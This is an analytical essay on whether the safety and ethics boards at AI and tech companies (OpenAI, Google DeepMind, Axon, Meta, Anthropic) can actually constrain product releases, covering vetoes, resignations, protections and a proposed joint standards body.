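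Google DeepMind says both its councils have the right to see information and to advise. They may have more influence than this suggests, because Ibrahim, as chief operating officer, can probably delay a model she thinks is unsafe without invoking a council. But that influence comes from her job, and would be lost if the company replaced her with someone less cautious. Insiders are also likely to hear about problems sooner than directors who meet occasionally. OpenAI's committee has a stronger legal position, but Google DeepMind's councils are probably better informed, so it isn't obvious which would stop more unsafe releases.

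An outsider has even less evidence about Google DeepMind, which has no equivalent of the California memorandum or Kolter's testimony. If either council has ever recommended against a launch, the useful evidence would be a record of the recommendation and of what management did next.

### What it means if a board has never blocked anything

If a board has never blocked a release, outsiders cannot tell why. The board may be powerless, it may have settled its objections in private before anyone called a vote, or the company may never have proposed an unsafe release.

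Suppose an outsider gives even odds that a board has real power. The company has launched 12 models and the board has blocked none. Suppose also that one proposed launch in 20 is unsafe, and that a board with power would block 80% of the unsafe ones, or 4% of all launches. (These figures are only an illustration.) The chance that such a board would block none of the 12 is

0.96¹² ≈ 61%.

A powerless board is certain to block none, so the chance that this board has power falls from 50% to

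0.61 / (0.61 + 1) ≈ 38%.

If the board settles nine out of ten objections before a formal decision, it blocks only 0.4% of launches. Its chance of blocking none of the 12 launches rises to about 95%, and the outsider's estimate falls only from 50% to 49%.

If a company were reckless and half of its proposed launches were unsafe, however, a board with power would have only a 0.2% chance of blocking none of them, so a record without vetoes would be strong evidence that the board lacked power. An outsider therefore can't learn much from the number of vetoes without some independent idea of how safe the company's proposals were.

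Other records would help to distinguish the three explanations.

| Record | Powerless board | Board that settles objections early | No unsafe release to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews finished before launch | Possibly many, but some launches go ahead without one | Nearly every launch | Nearly every launch |
| Conditions the board imposed | None, or only what the company already planned | Several, with changes to the model or its safeguards | Few, and mostly minor |
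| Launch dates moved after the board's questions | None | Some | Few |
| Outside tests of the version the board first saw | May find serious problems | Find problems that the company fixed before launch | Find few problems |

The number of reviews is the least informative of these, because a powerless board can conduct as many reviews as a powerful one. Conditions and dates are better evidence, especially together. Suppose a company planned to launch a model on 1 March, the board asked on 20 February for more tests, and the model came out on 22 March with a safeguard that the original plan lacked. The board probably made a difference, even though it never voted against anything. The last row helps distinguish a board that settles objections early from one with nothing to object to. It is also the hardest record to obtain, since companies rarely let outsiders test a version they decided not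 to release.

The second explanation fits OpenAI's committee best on the evidence so far. Kolter's testimony makes it unlikely that the committee is powerless, and its requests for data caused delays that would not appear in a count of vetoes. But his testimony covers only the period before the Hugging Face incident became public, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the two formal requests concerned serious dangers or minor gaps in the paperwork.

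OpenAI could answer much of this without revealing secrets by publishing the number of reviews, conditions and changed launch dates each year, and leaving out the details of each model. A company could manipulate such figures, for instance by planning an unrealistically early launch and then crediting its board with the delay. To prevent that, the company could file each planned date with an outsider before the board begins its review. For OpenAI, that outsider could be the California attorney general's office, since the memorandum already requires senior members of the business to be available to meet the office every quarter.

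## What happens when a board and its company disagree?

The company usually makes the final decision, unless the board has a formal power to delay or veto a release. Axon announced a Taser drone in 2022 soon after its AI ethics board voted against even a limited trial. OpenAI did shelve an erotic version of ChatGPT in 2026 after its advisory council objected, but staff and investors had objected too, so it is unclear how much the council influenced the decision.

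Open disagreement is the best available test of whether a board constrains its company, because one side has to give way and outsiders may be able to see which. When the two agree, the company does what it would have done anyway, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have listened to an objection.

The table compares four boards that could give advice but could not stop a product.

| | Google, 2019 | Axon, 2022 | DeepMind Health, 2016–2018 | OpenAI, 2025–2026 |
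|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company told the board beforehand | Nothing, since the board never met | Details of a police trial, but only two days' notice of a plan for schools | Whatever it asked for, according to DeepMind, though members reportedly disputed their access | The status of the plan, three months after announcing it publicly |
| What the board advised | Nothing | Not to run even the police trial | To be more open about the business model, among other things | Not to launch the feature |
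| What the company did | Closed the board after nine days | Announced the plan for schools, then paused it when nine members resigned | Replied publicly, then closed the board when the unit moved to Google | Delayed the feature, then shelved it |
| What outsiders could learn | That Google could easily close the board | The vote, after Axon had gone ahead, and the full reasons later | Yearly criticism and replies, but the dispute over access only from the press | The objection, from a press report about two months later |

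### Google closed its council before it met

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 to complement its internal process for applying its AI principles (Walker, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*). Google asked eight people to advise on questions such as facial recognition and bias in algorithms, and one declined within a week, according to Time. The council would have met four times that year (Adams, *Google Terminates AI Ethics Council After One Week*).

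One of the eight was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. On 1 April thousands of Google employees circulated a petition for her removal, citing her comments about transgender people and immigration (Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board*). Google ended the whole council on 4 April, saying it "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment, and promised to find other ways to get outside opinions.

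Because the council never met, nobody found out whether Google would have followed its advice. Google's dispute was with its critics, including many of its own employees, over who should be a member. Android Police (2019) suggested that Google had probably chosen people from across the political spectrum to head off complaints that it ignored conservatives. If so, removing James would have revived those complaints and keeping her would have prolonged the protest, so closing the council may have been the easiest option.

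Google closed the council by adding a note to the top of the post that had announced it. A company that can end a board so easily can also end one whose advice it dislikes, although this council had not yet given Google any advice. The employees clearly had more influence than the council, because Google responded to them within three days, though not in the way they had asked.

### Axon's board and the Taser drone

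Axon's board is a better test because it had given advice for years and Axon had followed some of it. In 2019 Axon announced that it would not put face recognition on its body cameras. It also accepted the board's objection to software that collects data from social media, according to Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones*. (The Policing Project is a research centre at New York University's law school.)

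The board, which included academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials, then spent more than a year on a proposal to let police try drones carrying Tasers (The Markup, 2023). Input reported that police would have used the drones only where they might keep an officer from having to fire a gun. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against even a limited pilot.

Later that month, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones for schools and other places at risk of mass shootings, with cameras streaming live video. The board had never reviewed that use. It had two days' notice of the announcement, according to a Protocol article quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ethics Shock*, and members pleaded with Axon to pull back.

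Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, argued that the drone could save lives and should be part of the public debate about school safety (Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*). He had already proposed drones in schools in a 2019 book (Fortune, 2022), so Axon could have asked the board about schools at any time while the board was reviewing the police version.

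Nine of the 12 members announced their resignations on 6 June. In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had joined believing they could influence the company, and that for a time they had. Smith responded that Axon was pausing the project to consult more widely, but did not directly address why its scope had changed, according to Futurism.

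Axon went ahead after the vote but paused after the resignations, so the resignations seem to have achieved more. But the announcement had also alarmed many people outside the board, so the resignations may not be the only reason Axon paused. Axon remained interested in drones after the pause and later bought a company that makes military ones.

Axon's restraint on face recognition lasted longer but also ended. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun testing Axon body cameras that compared faces with a watch list. Axon called this early field research, not a product launch. In 2019 the board had objected partly because it considered the technology too unreliable, so later improvements might justify a trial. But most of the people best placed to judge whether that objection still applied had left the board three years before the trial.

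### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind Health's reviewers had much better working conditions. DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought in 2014, created the panel in February 2016, at the same time as a unit that worked with Britain's National Health Service. DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) lists nine members, including Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, and Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament.

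In comments the Science Media Centre published when the first annual report came out, Hetan Shah, then the head of the Royal Statistical Society, praised DeepMind because the reviewers had "unfettered access", their own budget and no non-disclosure agreements. DeepMind's *Independent Reviewers* (2017), its formal response to that report, described the reviewers as free to ask any question and reach their own conclusions. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman wrote the foreword before reading the report, explaining that the company had chosen people "who could be angry and critical" (Suleyman and King, 2017, in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*). Welcoming a report before knowing how harsh it is carries some risk, which a company that expected to edit out the criticism would not need to take.

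DeepMind Health's independent reviewers criticised the company in 2018, calling on it to be more transparent about its business model and explain how it made money (Digital Health, *Deepmind Health should be ‘more transparent about business model’*, 2018). Their report that year also linked to DeepMind's agreements with hospitals and to outside reviews of its work, so readers could check some of the evidence (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018).

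DeepMind replied publicly to its independent reviewers each year. In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018), it acknowledged that the first report had raised important questions about data governance and its dealings with stakeholders. Outsiders can compare a public reply with the criticism and ask a year later what has changed, though the reply is weaker evidence than the change itself.

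In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the health unit would move to Google, and news emerged that the panel would close. The explanation in BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data also halts independent* was that the panel had been a governance structure for a British entity that would now become part of a global one. This is plausible, since a panel with British members and a focus on the National Health Service may suit a global business poorly.

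Later reports made the end of DeepMind's panel look less routine. Techzine, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that members had disagreed with DeepMind about their access to information on research and products, whether their recommendations were binding, and how independent DeepMind was from Google. A DeepMind spokesman told the Journal that the panel was unlikely to be the right structure for the future.

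The dispute over access is hard to reconcile with the full access that DeepMind had advertised. Access may have worsened after the first report, or the reviewers may have wanted to see work that DeepMind thought was outside their remit. Either way, they were free to criticise the company but had no power to keep the panel going. They lost their role just as Google's takeover made their question about the business model more pressing. The panel planned to publish a final report on the lessons it had learned, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*.

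### OpenAI's council and the adult mode

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. Its eight members came from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction (Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*). OpenAI had already consulted many of them informally. For example, it credited individual members with shaping the tone of the messages it sends to families when a teenager may be in distress.

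Hours later, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults, without warning OpenAI's staff first. He defended the plan by writing that OpenAI was not the world's "elected moral police" and said it was about treating adults like adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting on the council's reaction. When OpenAI briefed the members on the "adult mode" in January 2026, they unanimously opposed it. They argued that erotic chats could make users unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT emotionally and that minors would get around the protections. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council it planned to go ahead despite the members' concerns.

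OpenAI's own tests supported the concern about minors. It planned to estimate users' ages with AI and not to rely on identity checks, and at times the system had misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate would let in

0.12 × 100 million = 12 million

minors. Many of them would never have looked for erotica, but the number who did could still have been large.

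Readers of OpenAI's website would not have learned that the council had objected. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI wrote in *An update on our mental health-related work* that it was working closely with experts from the council and would soon let adults name a trusted contact, who would be notified if the adult might need support. The update did not mention the adult mode. When a company reports on its own board's work, it can publicise the advice it welcomed and leave out the rest.

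OpenAI first planned to launch the feature in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again, saying it wanted to focus on work that was "a higher priority for more users right now" (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*). Later that month it shelved the feature indefinitely and told the Financial Times that it would first do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments. In September the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

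The reason OpenAI gave in late March resembles the council's warning about emotional dependence, which is some evidence that the advice had an effect. But OpenAI had several other reasons to stop:

- Models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of illegal acts, which engineers found difficult to filter out.
- Some investors thought the feature offered too little profit to justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation.
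- Some employees doubted that it was compatible with OpenAI's mission.
- OpenAI was cutting back on consumer products, and closed its video app Sora in the same week.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) suggests the investors' objection may have been decisive. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) links the decision to preparations for a stock market listing and quotes a law school expert who saw it primarily as a business decision. AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) mentions objections from staff and investors but not from the council.

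The timing is also slight evidence against the council being the main cause, because OpenAI was still promising adult mode in March, about two months after the council unanimously objected. The council may have supplied arguments that staff and investors then used, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this without a record of who argued for what. In any case, OpenAI consulted the council too late for its advice to affect the public announcement.

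### How much a resignation reveals

People who resign from a board give up influence, status and sometimes pay, so few would do it over a trivial disagreement. When most of a board resigns together and explains why, outsiders can largely rule out personal reasons such as a new job.

Eight members of Axon's advisory board had voted against the police pilot, but nine resigned, so at least one who resigned had not voted against it. That person must have objected to something else, presumably the plan for schools or the way Axon had bypassed the board. The resignations are therefore better evidence than the vote of how Axon treated its advisers.

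But resignation usually comes late. Axon's board members left after the company had announced the drone, and they could no longer comment on its next proposal from inside. The company could also replace them with people who were easier to work with. A threat to resign might work earlier, but members usually make such threats in private, so the public mostly sees the ones that failed.

Confidentiality terms can keep outsiders from learning much from a resignation. DeepMind's reviewers had no non-disclosure agreements, but members of other boards may have signed terms that bar them from explaining why they left. OpenAI did not say in its announcement of its well-being council whether members may criticise the company in public. By June 2026 the same page listed six members instead of eight, with no explanation. Members may have left for ordinary reasons, so the change does not show that anyone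 resigned in protest.

A departure can also go unnoticed. Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left less than a year after joining, without a public announcement, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. Bakalar was an employee, not a safety board member, but a board member could leave just as quietly.

Members who stay and criticise the company in public risk a rebuke. According to Fortune (2024), Altman rebuked Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, for co-writing a paper on AI safety that implicitly criticised the company. Toner could vote on whether Altman remained chief executive, and an adviser without a vote probably has even more reason to keep quiet.

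### Why a lack of recorded dissent reveals little

A lack of recorded dissent is as ambiguous as a lack of vetoes. Members may be unable to say they disagree, or the company may not ask them about anything controversial. Before June 2022, Axon's board had recorded no objection to drones in schools, because Axon had never asked about them.

How much silence reveals depends on whether members are free to speak. Imagine 100 boards, 50 of which seriously disagreed with their companies last year. (The numbers are only an illustration.) If all the members have signed strict confidentiality agreements, perhaps five of the 50 disagreements become public. That leaves 95 boards with no recorded dissent, of which

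45 / 95 ≈ 47%

had a serious disagreement. An outsider who began at 50% has learned almost nothing from the silence. If members can publish whatever they like, perhaps 35 of the disagreements become public, leaving 65 silent boards. The share with a hidden disagreement is then

15 / 65 ≈ 23%.

If a board is free to publish but stays silent, that is weak evidence that its members are satisfied. But they may be satisfied because the company chose people who rarely object, or told them only what they wanted to hear.

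Objections that a company settles in private leave no public record, so the cases at Axon and OpenAI may make advisory boards look weaker than they usually are. Even Axon's board had some success before 2022, so judging its whole record by the drone dispute would be unfair.

### When dissent changes a product

A board's record is most informative when the board publishes an objection and the company then changes a product to meet it. The objection is evidence that members are willing to criticise the company, and the change is evidence that the company takes them seriously. Either is much less informative alone, as the table shows.

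| What outsiders see | What they can conclude | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No objection and no change | Very little | Google's council |
| An objection, but the company goes ahead | Members are independent-minded but can't constrain the company | Axon's announcement of the drone |
| A change, but the board's advice is not public or other pressures were strong | The company gave way to something, possibly the board | OpenAI's adult mode |
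| A published objection, followed by a change that meets it | The board probably constrained the company, if the change was costly | Axon's decision on face recognition in 2019, with some doubt about the cost |

How much a company gives up matters because it could stage a disagreement. It could propose a product it never meant to sell, let its board object, and then withdraw the proposal and thank the board. This is harder with a product that the company has already built or promised to customers. Axon's 2019 decision is the closest of these examples to the ideal, but if Axon had no face recognition product ready for its cameras, it gave up little by agreeing with its board.

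At OpenAI, Altman had publicly promised the feature before the council gave its advice, so outsiders could see that the company later changed course. But they learned of the council's advice only through the press. If the council had published its objection in January, outsiders could at least have compared its reasons with those OpenAI gave in March. They would still have had to weigh the objections of investors and staff.

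The main argument against publishing dissent is that it may make a board less effective. Managers who expect to read about a meeting in the news may tell the board less, and board members may be tempted to take positions that look good in public. Stopping a dangerous product matters more than making the objection public. A board can also be wrong, and following its advice would then make the product worse.

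These are good reasons not to publish everything at once, but they don't justify permanent secrecy. A board could publish its objections after the company has made its decision, leaving out technical details that might help competitors or attackers. DeepMind Health's reviewers published once a year, which gave the company time to respond and still let the public see what they had criticised. If a company releases a new model every month or two, a yearly report would often describe products the company had already replaced.

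## What protects a board from the company that created it?

A board is protected if its company can't act alone to choose the board's members, cut its funding or change its charter. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, has strong protection, but its binding power covers only individual posts. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has much broader power because it elects most of the company's directors. However, Anthropic's founders and employees can apparently overrule it if they act together.

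### Six ways to weaken a board

A company that dislikes its board can weaken it without openly rejecting its decisions, and each way of doing so calls for a different protection.

- It can appoint agreeable members. To prevent this, a charter can let members choose their successors, allow removal only for misconduct, and stagger the terms. If three of nine seats come up each year, a company that gains control of appointments needs two rounds to fill a majority. If every term lasts one year, it needs only one.
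- It can cut the budget. The usual protection is money that the company can't take back. Another is to have many payers, which is how the Marine Stewardship Council came to manage without Unilever. Money paid in advance still runs out, so a board with $120 million that spends $40 million a year has to think about renewal within three years.
- It can narrow the scope, for instance by treating a new kind of product as none of the board's business. A charter can let the board settle disputes about its own remit.
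- It can withhold information. The board then needs a right to question staff and see records directly, and to tell the public when the company refuses.
- It can change the charter. The protection is to require consent from the board or from an outsider, as OpenAI needs California's consent to end the memorandum behind its safety committee's powers.
- It can close the board, as Google did with its council in 2019. This is much harder if the board is a separate legal entity with its own money.

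The charter matters most, because a company that can rewrite it alone can remove all the other protections. But a board that nobody can change is also risky, because its members may turn out to be incompetent or pursue aims of their own.

### How Meta's board is protected

Meta, then called Facebook, put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. Trustees control the budget, so Meta can't take the money back after an unwelcome ruling. But Meta can decline to add more, and board members presumably know this.

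Meta chose the first four co-chairs, who then selected the other early members together with the company. A committee of the board now picks candidates, and the trustees formally appoint them. Members can serve up to three three-year terms. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for the content of a decision. Meta therefore had the most influence over appointments at the start and has less as the early members leave.

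Changing the charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the board's members. This is probably the board's best protection, since Meta can't reduce the board's formal powers unless most board members agree.

The board's rulings on whether a post stays up are binding unless following them would break the law. In January 2021 Facebook suspended Donald Trump's account indefinitely. The board upheld the suspension that May, but objected to the lack of an end date and gave Facebook six months to decide on a proportionate penalty. Facebook set the suspension at two years.

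The same case showed how a company can weaken a secure board by keeping it uninformed. Facebook's cross-check system gave posts by prominent users extra review before removal, but Facebook didn't mention it when it sent the Trump case to the board. After the Wall Street Journal described cross-check in September 2021, the board complained publicly that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming. The charter entitled the board to information it reasonably needed, but members had little reason to ask for details of a system they didn't know was important. Their freedom to complain in public was still useful, because Facebook then asked the board to review cross-check.

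### How much the board affects

The board can only advise Meta on policy, but Meta has to reply publicly. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two board members, reports that the board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part.

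Meta has fully or partly adopted around 225 of the board's recommendations. That would be a remarkable record for an advisory body if most of them were costly to Meta, but the total doesn't distinguish an expensive new safeguard from a small change to the wording of a rule, or full adoption from partial. It may also include changes Meta would have made without the board.

The board can only advise Meta on policy, so its members had no say in the changes Meta announced on 7 January 2025, even though they kept their jobs, their money and their freedom to speak. Meta said it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users. It also loosened its rules on hateful conduct and stopped scanning automatically for less serious violations. These were among the largest changes to Meta's content policy since the board began work, and none of them needed the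 board's approval. In April the board criticised Meta for announcing them hastily, without publishing any assessment of their effect on human rights.

Critics of the board argue that it reviews little of what matters. Its binding power doesn't extend to the systems that rank posts and so determine what most people see. It also decides very few cases. In its January 2025 announcement, Meta wrote that it had removed millions of pieces of content a day the previous month, and that one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes. If "millions" meant only two million and one removal in ten was wrong, Meta was making

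2,000,000 × 0.10 = 200,000

mistakes a day, about a thousand times as many as the number of cases the board has decided in its whole history.

Meta must consider applying a ruling to identical posts in the same context, but it may decline to follow the board's reasoning in its general rules. A supreme court also hears few cases, but its reasoning has wider effect because lower courts follow it. The board's broader influence therefore depends on its recommendations, and on whatever explains the 75%.

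### The members' case for similar bodies at AI companies

Yoshino and Lemos argue that AI companies should create independent bodies that decide specific cases and publish their reasons. They want such a body to have irrevocable funding, control over its own membership, and fixed, staggered terms that the company can't cut short without cause. They also say it should apply standards that the company can't change for convenience, and that the company should have to respond publicly even to advice it is free to reject.

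These Oversight Board members have an interest in the board's reputation, but they call it "far from perfect", and most of their conditions are easy to check against a charter. They are also right that the conditions don't depend on whether a company runs a social network or trains AI models, since irrevocable funding protects a critic in either case.

Timing is the harder problem. Meta can restore a post that it wrongly removed, so a ruling weeks later still helps. An AI company may be unable to undo the harm from releasing a dangerous model, especially if others have downloaded it. A board like Meta's would therefore suit recurring disputes over decisions that can be reversed later, such as account bans or the kinds of request a model refuses. To govern releases, it would have to decide before launch, so it would need test results in time.

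They cited Anthropic's trust as one example of oversight that needs to go further. They called it "genuinely innovative" but objected that outsiders could see almost nothing of how it operated, that its governing agreement was unpublished, and that its trustees serve only one-year terms. Anthropic disclosed more about the trust three months later, when it prepared to sell shares to the public.

### Who elects Anthropic's directors

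Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes how special classes of stock divide control of the company. The trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the remaining directors. In practice, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the trust fills four of the seven seats and the founders fill three.

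The trust is designed for five trustees, who choose their own successors and may not directly hold Anthropic stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, listed four at the time of the filing:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
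- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

Anthropic also says that trustees don't share in its profits. This removes one reason to favour a quick release, although trustees are still paid and may value the position. The ban on direct holdings doesn't rule out indirect ones, such as shares held through an investment fund.

The founders' control doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg reports that the seven founders have about 240 million ordinary shares each, or 1.68 billion in total, and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of Anthropic. The founders therefore own roughly 10%. If they keep their pledge to give away 80% of their equity, they will own about 2% but still cast 50.1% of the vote through the Class F share. Most of them have to agree on how to vote it, or it votes in the same proportions as the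 public's shares. The Class F share disappears if the founders' holding company has fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

The trust has four of the board's seven seats, but its control over one of them, held by a "designated" director, is limited. When the trust nominates that director, or removes the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. Without that seat, the trust and the founders have three directors each, so employees could decide which side has the majority in a serious dispute.

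A vacancy can have a similar effect. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted on 7 October that one of the trust's four directors had resigned in May and that the trust had not yet chosen a replacement. That left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders, and under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties. The trust still had the power to fill the seat, but until it did, it couldn't outvote management's side.

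### Who can change the trust's powers

Anthropic's trust has always had an override. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, described a failsafe that allowed a supermajority of stockholders to change it. The size of the required supermajority would rise over time. The failsafe addresses the worry that nobody could correct the board, and the rising threshold makes the trust harder to change as the company gains experience with it.

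*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, argued that stockholders might never have to use the override, because the threat alone could keep trustees from acting against stockholders' interests. It also criticised Anthropic for not publishing the percentages. The objection is strong because trustees who expect to be overridden may avoid opposing the company, and outsiders would then see only a trust that agrees with it.

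The stock market listing changed who could override the trust. Under the new structure, public investors can't veto Anthropic's safety mission alone, because their shares never carry more than 49.9% of the general vote. In June, before the filing, Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, reported the warning that Wall Street could do so. The greater threat to the trust's independence now comes from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees other than the founders receive another special class of stock, Class E, which carries votes only on certain limited matters.

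The trust's power has no end date, but the trustees don't have the final word on whether it continues. Stokel-Walker writes that changing the structure would take substantial agreement from several parties. How much protection this gives depends on the exact votes required. If a change needed two-thirds of the general vote, the founders would start with 50.1% and need another 16.6 points, or a third of the votes carried by the public's class of shares. At an 85% threshold, they would need 70% of those votes.

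An employee vote is a real obstacle if employees joined for the mission and are willing to oppose their managers. But the founders run the company that employs them, and many employees would gain financially from faster growth. When OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023, an employee revolt and pressure from investors brought him back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Anthropic's rules in effect give its employees a limited version of the power OpenAI's employees had, which they could use to help the trust or defeat it.

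The trust is easier to change without its consent than Meta's board is. However, loops found that under the charter in force before the listing, nobody could convert the trust's special share into ordinary stock unless the trust agreed, and inferred that any way around this was in the unpublished trust agreement. This protection is of limited use if that agreement lets others change what the trust may do.

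### What the trust can do about a release

The trust can't veto a particular model. According to Popular AI (2026), *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They can advise and choose directors who take safety seriously. loops adds that Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which would give the trust time to act through its directors.

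To stop a release against management's wishes, the trustees would first have to learn about the danger and persuade a majority of the directors to intervene. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace them, but they would have to find new ones willing to serve, and the employees might have to vote on one seat. The new directors would then have to overrule the chief executive. The trust could plausibly do all this in a slow crisis over the company's direction, but it would be difficult in the week before a launch.

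It isn't clear that the directors normally decide on releases. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit mandate for management to defer to the directors. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, says the filing does show who can pause a release, but asks whether that authority would survive a missed revenue target. Either way, the trustees don't have the power to pause a release. OpenAI's committee has much more direct power over a single model.

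Defenders can argue that the power to choose directors matters more than power over individual releases. Directors can replace a chief executive who keeps proposing reckless releases, whereas a release committee would have to object to each one. Trustees who stay out of product decisions may also find it easier to judge the company's overall direction. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation strengthens this argument, because it allows directors to weigh safety against shareholders' profits. Frazier called the arrangement "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen", but also a gamble on the trustees' character, since the founders helped choose the first ones.

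Mowshowitz's main criticism is that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The list of trustees partly supports this, since none of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety. Their experience in public health, central banking and national security may help them recognise a badly run institution, but it is less useful for judging whether a model's test results are alarming. For that, they will depend heavily on advisers, and perhaps on Anthropic's own staff.

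The standard the trustees are supposed to protect is also vague. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), experts said Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expected the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. Trustees and management could then disagree about what the mission requires without either side being clearly wrong, which would make it harder for the trustees to justify removing a director.

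### The two boards compared

| Way to weaken the board | Meta's Oversight Board | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | Members choose candidates for three-year terms; Meta helped choose the first members | Trustees choose their successors for one-year terms; founders helped choose the first trustees |
| Budget | Meta can't take back money in the trust, but can decline to add more | Trustees receive pay and may not directly hold stock |
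| Scope | Binding on single posts, advisory on policy | Elects most directors, but has no authority over daily management |
| Information | Can request what a case needs, and can complain publicly | Advance notice of certain actions before the listing; otherwise relies largely on directors and managers |
| Changes to the charter | Need the board's own consent | Founders and employees can apparently overrule the trust |
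| Closure | A separate entity with its own money, but only while the money lasts | No end date, but open to the same override |

Meta could fix its board's main weakness by agreeing not to put some policy changes into effect until the board has approved them, or at least reviewed them. Meta would be giving up much more than it does now, when the board can embarrass the company over a policy but can't delay it.

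Anthropic could require the trustees' consent for any change to their powers, unless a court finds that they have abused their position. This would keep a remedy for bad trustees while taking the decision away from the people the trust is supposed to supervise. Anthropic could also let the trustees delay a release for a fixed period, to give them time to use their existing power over directors.

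## Is a standards body founded by several AI companies more credible than one company's board?

A joint body is more credible than one company's board if it can punish members that break its rules and they can't avoid punishment by leaving. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, but nobody has explained publicly how it would punish members or keep them from leaving to avoid punishment. Judging by press reports, it would have less power over a release than OpenAI's own safety committee. It could, however, hold rivals to the same rules, which no company's board can do.

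Other industries have set up joint standards bodies, both with and without penalties. US chemical companies ran a joint programme without penalties, and its members cut pollution no faster than other companies. Nuclear plant operators seem to have done better with an institute whose ratings affected their insurance premiums and which was backed by a strict regulator.

### What is known about the plan

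Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published the original proposal on 14 July 2026. It called for a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. Developers would at first share their models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)). The body would create benchmarks for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity (SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026)). If it found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown in development (Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026)).

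The proposal quickly won support from people whose companies would be subject to it, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella (Peers, *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei favoured something stronger, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, which would have the power from its first day to block a model's release.

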